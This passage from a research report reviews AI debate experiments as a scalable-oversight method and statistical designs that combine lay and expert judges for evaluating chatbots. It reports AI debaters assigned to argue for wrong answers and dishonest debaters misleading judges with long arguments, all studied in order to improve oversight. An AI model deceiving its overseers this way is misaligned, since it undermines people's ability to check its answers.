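With GPT-4 advising, judges were no more accurate in debate (78%) than in consultancy (80%). GPT-4 quoted little new evidence and lied unconvincingly. Judges were right only 74% of the time when it argued for the right answer, but 87% of the time when it argued for the wrong one. Human consultants who argued for the wrong answer fooled judges 40% of the time.

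In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) got better debates from AI advisers by having GPT-4 Turbo write 16 versions of each argument and submit the one that a model rated most persuasive. They recruited 30 judges through Pareto, an annotation platform, trained them, and kept 21 based on their agreement with one another and the quality of their explanations. They deliberately did not select judges by accuracy, since an overseer of a future system might have no answer key.

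The 21 judges gave 953 verdicts in the test phase. They were right 88% of the time after a debate, 78% after a consultancy and 60% with no help. Letting judges question the debaters made no difference to accuracy. If the within-judge correlation is 0.05, as in the earlier calculations, the 953 verdicts carry about as much information as 296 verdicts each given by a different person. That is still far more than anyone has collected from debates between real specialists.

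Debate doesn't always help judges on these stories. In two experiments from 2022, Parrish and colleagues gave judges 90 seconds with the text and then one or two rounds of debate, but the debate did not significantly improve their accuracy. Michael and colleagues suspect that the judges learned as much from skimming as from the advisers, and that advisers who expect at most one rebuttal have less reason to avoid lying. So the size of the effect depends partly on how thoroughly the experimenter hides the text.

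### Weaker models in place of human judges

Human judges are slow even when the task requires no special knowledge. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) replaced them with language models, mostly weaker than the Gemini 1.5 Pro models that debated, so they could run nine tasks with 128 questions each. They considered the hidden text an artificial limit on the judge, because future systems will probably surpass people in reasoning and knowledge as well as in access to documents.

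In three of the tasks, the debaters could read an article that the judge could not. In five others, on subjects such as mathematics, logic and graduate-level science, the judge and debaters had the same information but differed in knowledge or reasoning ability. The last task added images, which both the judge and the debaters could see.

Debate beat consultancy on all nine tasks. Consultancy is a weak baseline, as Kenton and colleagues acknowledge, because the experimenters make the consultant argue for the wrong answer half the time. A judge who answers alone is a better baseline. On the hidden-text tasks, judges did better with debate than alone, and better still when they could read the article. On the other tasks, debate gave a weaker judge a small advantage or none.

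These results suggest that much of the benefit in the story experiments came from passing on missing facts. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) gives the same explanation, that debate over a hidden passage can succeed by revealing evidence the judge lacks. However, Kenton and colleagues suspect that their judges had learned to answer questions rather than assess debates, a task people may find more natural. Their results are therefore weak evidence about human judges.

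### Judges who lack knowledge or hold false beliefs

Two more recent studies asked people about the real world, where judges already have opinions. Rahman and colleagues, in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), studied contested factual claims and compared judges who held mainstream beliefs with judges who were sceptical of them. They were interested in a gap in belief, because a sceptic may have seen the relevant facts and rejected them. Debate did better than consultancy and improved human accuracy. Carro, Mester and colleagues, in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), report a larger improvement in a similar study.

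Carro and colleagues ran that later study with 507 people from Prolific. They wrote 100 pairs of true and false statements about ten unfamiliar developments in science and technology, such as mirror life and supersonic aircraft. About half the participants started with a false general belief about their topic, for instance that supersonic aircraft had never existed. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated each pair, one arguing for each statement, in three turns of up to 100 words each. Participants lacked knowledge of the topics themselves, rather than access to a hidden text.

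Accuracy rose significantly, from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028), among participants who judged a debate by themselves. It fell from 51.3% to 48.8% among those who had a consultant.

| Experiment | Advisers | Judges | Gap | Accuracy without or before help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | Human | 19 people at a university | Hidden story | Near even odds | 74% | 84% |
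| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | Drawn from the same people | Hidden story | Near even odds | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | 21 trained people | Hidden story | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | Language model | Hidden story | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| Carro and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5 | Prolific participants | Real knowledge | 41% (debate), 51% (consultancy) | 49% | 58% |

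The gain in Carro and colleagues' study is less impressive than it looks. The debate group started below 50%, so random guessing would have produced over half of the gain. The percentages fit a final score of 53 right answers out of 92, and guessing would do at least that well about 9% of the time. The difference between the final scores for debate and consultancy is also too small to be significant in groups of this size. Better evidence comes from a larger pool that also includes people who read a debate before discussing it in a group. In that pool, 61.3% were right after the debate, which is unlikely to be due to chance. The group discussion did not improve accuracy further.

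The reference judgement is another weakness, because Carro and colleagues wrote the statements themselves and no domain experts checked them. A participant who knew the subject better than the researchers could have been marked wrong for a correct answer. This risk is lower for questions about a story, because several people have read the whole text and agreed on the answer.

Debate raised accuracy by 28 points in Khan and colleagues' experiment and by 16 in this one, although this one used much more capable debaters. The whole difference shouldn't be attributed to the hidden text, because Khan and colleagues' judges had weeks of practice, verified quotations and no prior opinion about the story, while each Prolific participant read one short debate.

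### What a quotation can't convey

Hiding a text makes an otherwise impractical experiment possible. It meets most of Irving and Askell's criteria, with known answers and enough people for a statistical test. The experimenter also controls how much more the debaters know than the judge. If a debate between two tax lawyers misleads a lay judge, it is hard to say whether the method failed, the honest lawyer argued badly, or the lawyers' agreed answer was wrong. With a story, a researcher can check the text. Khan and colleagues did this for every wrong verdict and found that in 67% of them the honest debater had chosen poor quotations, a problem that better debaters could correct.

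The objection is that withholding a story hides only facts that any reader understands once someone points them out. A judge who reads that Pashkov left an invoice in a stolen car knows at once what it means. In the wisdom-tooth case at the beginning of this report, an adviser could quote the X-ray report accurately, and the lay judge would still not know whether a competent dentist would have operated. Michael and colleagues raise this problem themselves, doubting that short quotations can convey an expert's trained intuition or practical know-how, which may come from many examples that no single passage sums up.

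In one of the informal debates that Irving and Askell organised between specialists, the lay judge misunderstood the question about P and BPP and chose the liar. This judge also had genuine text to rely on, because the debaters could point to a snippet of a mathematical definition on Wikipedia, but the judge needed to understand it. Letting the judge ask questions seemed to help in the second debate but made no difference in Khan and colleagues' story debates, perhaps because those judges lacked information rather than concepts. Two informal debates are too few to establish that.

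Long arguments cause a different problem. Michael and colleagues describe experiments from 2020 in which Barnes and Christiano had people debate counterintuitive physics questions. A dishonest debater could build a long argument from many pieces, and the honest debater would know it was wrong but be unable to say where, so the judge couldn't tell it from a legitimate long argument. Michael and colleagues did not find this a significant problem in their story debates. That is encouraging if the reason is that quotations keep debaters honest, but it may only mean that questions about stories don't need long chains of reasoning.

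The choice of questions also removes many of the cases that call for expert judgment. Khan and colleagues used only questions on which every reader with unlimited time had picked the same answer and called it unambiguous. That is sensible when an experiment needs an answer key, but it would exclude most of the mental-health responses on which Jafari and colleagues' psychiatrists disagreed. Only 12% of debates failed, but even after this filter, 26% of those failures (about 3% of all debates) involved an answer that was hard to demonstrate by quotation. That share could be much larger on specialist questions.

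Khan and colleagues also tested how much a language model judge's accuracy depends on the quotations. Accuracy fell when debaters could argue but not quote, and it was highest when they could only quote. The researchers conclude that without verified evidence, a dishonest debater could invent a different story. They expect other subjects to need their own kinds of evidence, such as experimental data in physics, but they leave open whether debate would work where the evidence is a whole body of research.

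People who judge a story debate also start with no reason to favour either answer. Recchia and colleagues point out that someone overseeing a real system will often know which answer it gave and expect it to be right, so the debate has to overcome a belief that the hidden-text design leaves out.

These results support the fairly narrow claim that an opponent helps a lay judge when the dispute depends on evidence the judge can understand and verify. Some specialist disputes meet this condition, such as whether the 2015 planning order limits the colour of a fence, because an adviser can quote the order. I know of no reason to expect the 88% to carry over to disputes that don't meet it, such as whether a chatbot's reply would drive away a suicidal user.

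### Judges above and below a threshold

In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell suggest that debate works as an amplifier, so the outcome depends on the judge as well as the question. A judge who is biased but willing to change their mind can follow arguments they would never have thought of and reach better answers than they could alone. But if a judge readily accepts whatever confirms a bias, the debaters have a reason to exploit it, and the judge ends up worse off. If so, there is some level of ability above which debate helps and below which it does harm. Irving and Askell call this only an intuition, and add that the range between harm and help could be very wide or the threshold could differ from question to question.

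Results from language-model judges provide some support. When Carro and colleagues gave their debates to three small open models without assigning them any beliefs, all three became less accurate, with Gemma-3-4B falling from 72.3% to 47.5%. GPT-5.2, a far stronger judge, rose from 84.8% to 90.4%. But Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the drop narrowly missed statistical significance, so a judge's accuracy before the debate isn't enough to predict whether debate will raise or lower it. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate may work best when the gap between judge and debaters is neither too small nor too large.

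The evidence on people is thinner, partly because the text was hidden from the judges. Judges who start at even odds have no well-founded view for the debaters to undermine, so these experiments can show debate helping more easily than they can show it doing harm. The judges were also unusually good. Michael and colleagues relied largely on competitive debaters, and the best two were right in all 36 of the human debates they judged. Khan and colleagues dropped nine of their 30 recruits. If there is a threshold, both groups of judges were probably above it on questions about short stories.

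Carro and colleagues' participants were closer to ordinary crowdworkers and started with beliefs that a debate could make worse. On average they improved. Those who were less confident beforehand gained about four points more than the others, but the difference was not significant. To test the conjecture properly, researchers would have to use separate questions to measure each person's skill at weighing arguments, then show everyone the same debates on a subject they partly know and check whether the weakest judges do worse afterward than before.

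## Combining a few expert judgements with many lay ones

Oversight experiments keep experts away from the lay judges because the experimenters want to study the lay judges' ignorance. A team that only wants reliable verdicts can have the two groups work together. Experts can help select and train the lay judges, write a checklist for them, or settle the items they disagree about. They can also judge a random sample of items, which lets the team measure the lay judges' errors and correct for them.

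### Choosing and training lay judges

A screening test needs items that an expert has already answered. Suppose half of the people who sign up judge 60% of items correctly and the other half judge 80% correctly. If the researcher keeps anyone who gets at least 15 of 20 test items right, about 80% of the better judges pass, but only 13% of the weaker ones. Average accuracy rises from 70% to 77%, so by the 1/(2p − 1)² rule, a comparison of two systems needs only a little over half as many judgements.

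Fewer than half of the recruits pass, so the researcher collects about 43 test answers for every judge kept. If a test answer costs as much as a real one, screening pays for itself only when each remaining judge does at least 50 items. When each judge does that many, their personal habits start to matter.

Khan and colleagues selected their debate judges partly by how well they agreed with one another, which requires no expert answers. But when an answer misleads most judges, anyone who sees through it will disagree with the majority, so this filter can remove the most useful judges. A test with expert answers also misses shared errors unless it includes some items that fool most lay readers. No pass mark will help with questions that nobody in the pool can answer, such as when the time limit for a malpractice claim begins to run.

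The evidence for training is weaker. Brief training did little to help readers tell GPT-3's writing from a human's, and Bowman and colleagues' participants hardly improved even though they saw the right answer after every question. Changing the task can do more. In *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation*, Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang (2018) asked Mechanical Turk workers to edit computer-written news summaries as well as rate them. Relative to the real differences between summaries, the workers' disagreement in how much they edited was about a third as large as their disagreement in overall ratings. But the summaries themselves still varied in quality, so on these figures editing would cut the number of judgements needed by only about a third, and an edit cost about $0.40, compared with $0.15 for a rating.

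### Checklists written by experts

Experts can write down once what a good answer must contain, and lay judges can then apply those criteria to thousands of answers. *A Scalable Framework for Evaluating Health Language Models*, a Google study of advice on diabetes, heart disease and obesity, replaced rating scales with a small set of targeted yes/no questions that break a broad judgement into parts. Expert and non-expert raters agreed more when they used the yes/no questions, and took about half as long.

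Halving the time a lay judgement takes also halves its cost. The higher agreement is harder to interpret, because judges who share a checklist can all miss the same fault if it isn't on the list.

A better test is to compare checklist verdicts with the judgements of experts who did not write the checklist. *RubricsTree* (2026) did this for AI health assistants, using an automated judge that applied a checklist of yes/no questions curated by experts. The judge's scores had an intraclass correlation of 0.876 with those of six other experts, compared with 0.291 for a method already used in industry that scores answers as a whole against general principles. On individual criteria, kappa rose from 0.431 to 0.787. The result suggests that well-written questions can replace much of a judge's expertise. However, no lay people took part, and language models have medical knowledge that most lay readers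 lack. A lay reader would still struggle to judge whether, for example, a dose is safe for someone with kidney disease.

Szymanski and colleagues propose writing criteria in stages, with experts going first and lay users then adding criteria about usability. Language models can help with routine checks, but in the study they mostly wrote low-level procedural criteria and, unlike the experts and lay users, did not add criteria in response to errors or gaps in the answers. A checklist written entirely by a model could therefore lack criteria for the faults in the answers.

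### Sending disputed items to experts

Lay judges could also handle most items themselves and pass only the difficult ones to an expert. A common way to find the difficult ones is to look for disagreement. For example, five lay judges could vote on each answer, with an expert settling every 3–2 split.

| Kind of item | Items | Chance that a lay judge is right | Sent to the expert | Wrong verdicts left |
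|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 800 | 90% | 65 | fewer than 1 |
| Uncertain | 100 | 50% | 63 | 19 |
| Misleading | 100 | 10% | 8 | 92 |

A plain majority vote would get about 156 answers wrong. The expert reduces that to 111 with about 135 judgements, mostly by settling uncertain items. But the expert sees only eight of the 100 misleading items, because lay judges mostly agree about those. **Sending only disputed items to experts misses the errors that lay judges share.** Even if the expert judged every item without a unanimous verdict, which would take about 460 judgements, 59 misleading items would never reach the expert.

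If the expert reviewed only the disputed items, the team would not learn that 13% of the clearer votes are wrong. It would see the expert overturn about a third of the 3–2 majorities and might assume that the clearer votes were reliable. An expert who also judged a random 50 of the clearer votes would find about six errors. The team could then estimate the accuracy of the whole set by using the expert's verdicts for the disputed items and the error rate in the random sample for the rest.

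Escalation can also distort a comparison between systems. Suppose system A makes fluent mistakes that every lay judge accepts, while system B makes clumsy ones that split the vote. The expert will see only B's mistakes and mark them wrong, so A's will still count as correct. In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) warn of a related problem with AI judges that abstain when unsure. The results will be biased if the abstentions depend on how well the evaluated model performs.

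### Deriving the correction

When a study needs an average and not a verdict on every item, a random expert sample can do more than reveal errors. Suppose experts judge n randomly chosen items, and lay judges judge the same n items plus N others. The estimate of what the experts' average would be on all such items is

estimate = expert average + w × (lay average on the N items − lay average on the n items)

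The bracket shows whether the experts' items were typical. Suppose experts accept 54 of their 100 answers, and lay judges accept 56 of the same 100 but only 50% of another 2,000. The experts' answers were apparently better than average, so the experts' 54% is probably too high. With a weight w of 0.67, the estimate falls by four points to 50%. If lay judges are too generous by the same amount on both sets, the error cancels out in the bracket. If the experts' items are a random sample, the bracket averages zero over repeated studies, so the estimate is unbiased for any fixed w.

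The weight affects only the precision. Let σ_E² and σ_L² be the variances of single expert and lay labels, and C their covariance. Then

variance = σ_E²/n + w²σ_L²(1/n + 1/N) − 2wC/n

With experts alone, the variance would be σ_E²/n. The term with w² is the noise that the lay averages add, and the term with C is the noise they cancel. Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives the best weight,

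w = C / [σ_L²(1 + n/N)]

Since C² = ρ²σ_E²σ_L², where ρ is the correlation between expert and lay labels on the same item, putting this weight back into the formula gives

variance = (σ_E²/n) × [1 − ρ²/(1 + n/N)]

Chaganty and colleagues introduced this method to the evaluation of language systems in 2018, using automatic scores as the cheap labels. In *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023), Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues extended it to many other statistical problems and gave it its current name. *PPI++* (Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic, 2023) added a weight that adjusts automatically to the quality of the cheap labels. Survey statisticians had long used equivalent estimators, as Mani, Xu and colleagues note in *No Free Lunch* (2025).

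If both groups split their yes/no labels evenly, ρ equals twice the agreement rate minus one. The table shows how many expert labels alone would be as informative as 100 expert labels combined with lay ones.

| Agreement between lay and expert labels | ρ | 100 expert labels with 2,000 lay labels are worth | With unlimited lay labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.2 | 104 | 104 |
| 75% | 0.5 | 131 | 133 |
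| 85% | 0.7 | 188 | 196 |
| 95% | 0.9 | 438 | 526 |

At 85% agreement, for example, adding the lay judgements multiplies the expert-only variance by 1 − 0.49/1.05, or 0.533. The 100 expert judgements then give the same precision as about 188 (100/0.533) would alone, and the margin of error on a share near 50% falls from 9.8 points to 7.2.

As N grows, n/N approaches zero and the factor approaches 1 − ρ². Adding lay labels, however many, can therefore make an expert sample worth at most 1/(1 − ρ²) times its size, or about twice its size in the 85% case. With 2,000 lay labels the study already has most of that benefit, so a team that wants more precision should spend its money on experts or on raising ρ, for instance with a better checklist. Dorner and colleagues prove that for yes/no labels and a random expert sample, no unbiased method can beat this limit unless it also uses information about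 the individual items.

### Why agreement can mislead

A high agreement rate doesn't guarantee a high correlation. If experts accept 90% of a chatbot's answers and lay judges accept 90% at random, the two groups agree on 82% by chance, but the correlation ρ is zero and the lay labels are useless for predicting the experts' judgements.

The correlation between lay and expert labels, ρ, tends to be lower when most of a system's answers are good. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) shows how to calculate ρ from the share of good answers and from how often lay labels are right on good and bad ones. If lay judges are right 85% of the time on both kinds, ρ is 0.7 when half the answers are good but 0.51 when 90% are. In the second case, adding 2,000 lay labels to 100 expert labels gives the same precision as about 132 expert labels alone, compared with 188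 in the first.

Dorner and colleagues prove a more general version. If lay judges agree with the experts no more often than the system gives a good answer, ρ² can't exceed one half, and lay labels can at most double the effective size of the expert sample. The condition doesn't hold in the earlier example, where lay judges agreed with experts 85% of the time about a system that was right half the time. It will hold more often as systems improve. Dorner and colleagues mainly had AI judges in mind, but they say the result also applies to crowdworkers.

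Leaving lay judgements uncorrected can be much worse than correcting them for little gain. Suppose lay judges answer 70% of a set of two-option questions correctly, and they mark a system correct when it agrees with them. Systems A and B both get all of those questions right. A also gets a third of the rest right, for a true accuracy of 80%, and B gets two-thirds of the rest right, for 90%. When a system and the judges are both wrong, they have chosen the same option and the judges mark the system correct, so A scores 90% and B scores 80%. Dorner and colleagues prove that the judge's ranking is the exact reverse of the true one whenever every system is right on all the questions that the judge gets right.

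### Measured gains

Reported savings are modest. Chaganty and colleagues saved 7 to 13% of the cost of human judgements on summaries and answers to questions, partly because their automatic scores were poor. Dorner and colleagues report that in later applications the effective sample size rarely grew by more than 50% and never doubled. They also calculated the best possible gain on two well-known tests of language models, and it was below a factor of two except when leading models judged a much weaker one.

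The other obstacle was noise in the reference judgements. Chaganty and colleagues used crowdworkers' judgements as their standard, and the workers often disagreed with one another. Even perfect automatic scores would have made the sample only as informative as one about three times its size. Disagreement among experts limits the gain in the same way. In Jafari and colleagues' study, the intraclass correlation between single psychiatrists' ratings of correctness was 0.204. A lay judge who perfectly predicted the psychiatrists' average rating could therefore make the expert sample as informative as one at most 1/(1 − 0.204), or 1.26, times its size.

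*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) applied the correction to comparisons between translation systems, using human ratings from six datasets and, again, automatic scores as the cheap labels. In one case, the uncorrected scores gave very narrow 95% confidence intervals that contained the true difference only about 30% of the time. The corrected intervals contained it close to 95% of the time and were still narrower than those from human ratings alone.

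Gao and colleagues also found that, when two systems are compared using plenty of cheap labels, the share of human ratings saved is about the squared correlation between the *differences* in the systems' human scores and the differences in their cheap ones. Lay judges might, like experts, give low scores to answers on hard topics and high scores to answers on easy ones, without noticing which of two chatbots answered each question better. Their scores would then correlate well with the experts' for each chatbot separately but be useless for comparing the two. Gao and colleagues recommend testing both systems on the same inputs. Using different inputs for each raised the variance of human-only comparisons by 16% to 181% on average, depending on the dataset.

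### Too few expert labels

The formula assumes that the researcher knows the best weight, but in practice the researcher has to estimate it from the same few items that experts have labelled. Mani and colleagues calculated that, with this estimated weight, the correction improves on experts alone only when ρ is greater than 1/√(n − 2), if the labels follow a normal distribution and lay labels are unlimited. That threshold is about 0.10 with 100 expert labels and 0.24 with 20. Lay judges with a ρ of 0.2 would therefore slightly help a study with 100 expert labels and harm one with 20. Yes/no labels don't follow a normal distribution, so these thresholds are only a guide.

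Estimating the weight and the margin of error from the same labels also makes the result look too certain. In one of Mani and colleagues' tests, on protein-structure data with 20 gold-standard labels, the 95% intervals contained the right answer only 87% of the time, even though ρ was 0.81. A researcher can avoid this by splitting the expert labels in half, using each half to set the weight for the other, and averaging the two estimates. With 20 labels, however, this raises the required correlation to about 0.35. Gao and colleagues found that the usual test can produce too many false positives in small samples, and they offer a permutation test as a more reliable alternative.

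Collecting more expert judgements avoids most of these problems, but not those that come from the experts themselves. The correction estimates the experts' average verdict, including any bias they share. It also can't make up for having too few experts, because lay labels don't show how experts' standards differ.

### One study with $5,000

Suppose a dental service has to choose between two chatbots. It has thousands of patients' questions, each answered by both, and $5,000 to find out which one dentists would prefer. A dentist paid $100 an hour needs 15 minutes to compare two answers properly, so each comparison costs $25. A lay judge paid $12 an hour takes five minutes, so each comparison costs $1.

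The margins in the table are for the share of questions on which chatbot B wins. They assume that this share is near 50%, that the questions are a random sample, and that each judgement comes from a different person.

| Design | Who judges what | 95% margin, in points | Conclusion it would support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dentists only | 200 questions, one dentist each | ±6.9 | How often dentists prefer B |
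| Lay judges only | 5,000 questions, one lay judge each | ±1.4 | How often lay people prefer B |
| Correction | 875 questions, one lay judge each; dentists also judge a random 165 of them | ±5.9 at 85% agreement, ±7.5 at 60% | How often dentists prefer B |
| Checklist and correction | Dentists spend 10 hours writing a checklist; lay judges apply it to 1,500 questions; dentists judge a random 100 of them | ±7.2 at 85% agreement, ±4.8 at 95% | How often dentists prefer B, and which required points each chatbot leaves out |
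| Escalation and random check | 300 questions, three lay judges each; dentists judge the 115 or so split votes and a random 49 of the others | about ±6 if lay errors are independent, about ±8 if an eighth of unanimous verdicts are wrong | Which chatbot did better on each of the 300 questions, with a known error rate |

The lay-only design has by far the smallest margin, but it would suit only a service that wanted to know what patients prefer.

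Escalation makes sense if the service needs a verdict on each question, perhaps to build a test set for future chatbots. If each lay judge agreed with the dentists 85% of the time and erred independently, only about one of the 185 unanimous verdicts would be wrong. If the dentists overturned five of the 49 unanimous verdicts they checked, the service would know that lay judges were making the same mistakes and that it shouldn't use the remaining unanimous verdicts as an answer key.

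The checklist takes a fifth of the budget before anyone judges an answer. For a single study, it is worthwhile only if it raises agreement well above 85%. It makes more sense if the service plans to test new chatbots every few months, because later studies can reuse it.

To find out which chatbot dentists prefer, the main choice is between dentists alone and the correction, and it depends on prices and on ρ. If x is the square root of the lay price divided by the expert price, the best mixture beats experts alone when

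ρ > 2x / (1 + x²)

Here x is √(1/25), or 0.2, so ρ must exceed 0.38, or 69% agreement. If a dentist needed only five minutes, the price ratio would be about 8 to 1 and the threshold would rise to 81%. Even with 85% agreement, the best mixture would then make the budget go only 9% further than dentists alone. Lay labels that someone has already paid for are always worth trying if enough experts are available to estimate the weight.

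The service doesn't yet know the agreement rate, so it should start with 40 random questions and have a dentist and a lay judge assess each one. This costs $1,040, and the judgements still count towards the final result under either design. If the two groups agree on about 85% of the questions, the service should continue with the correction and recruit 33 dentists for five questions each rather than five dentists for 33 each. If they agree on only 55%, it should spend the rest of the budget on dentists. A pilot of 40 can easily be wrong by 10 points, so a result near 69% won't show which design is more precise, but at that level of agreement the difference is small.
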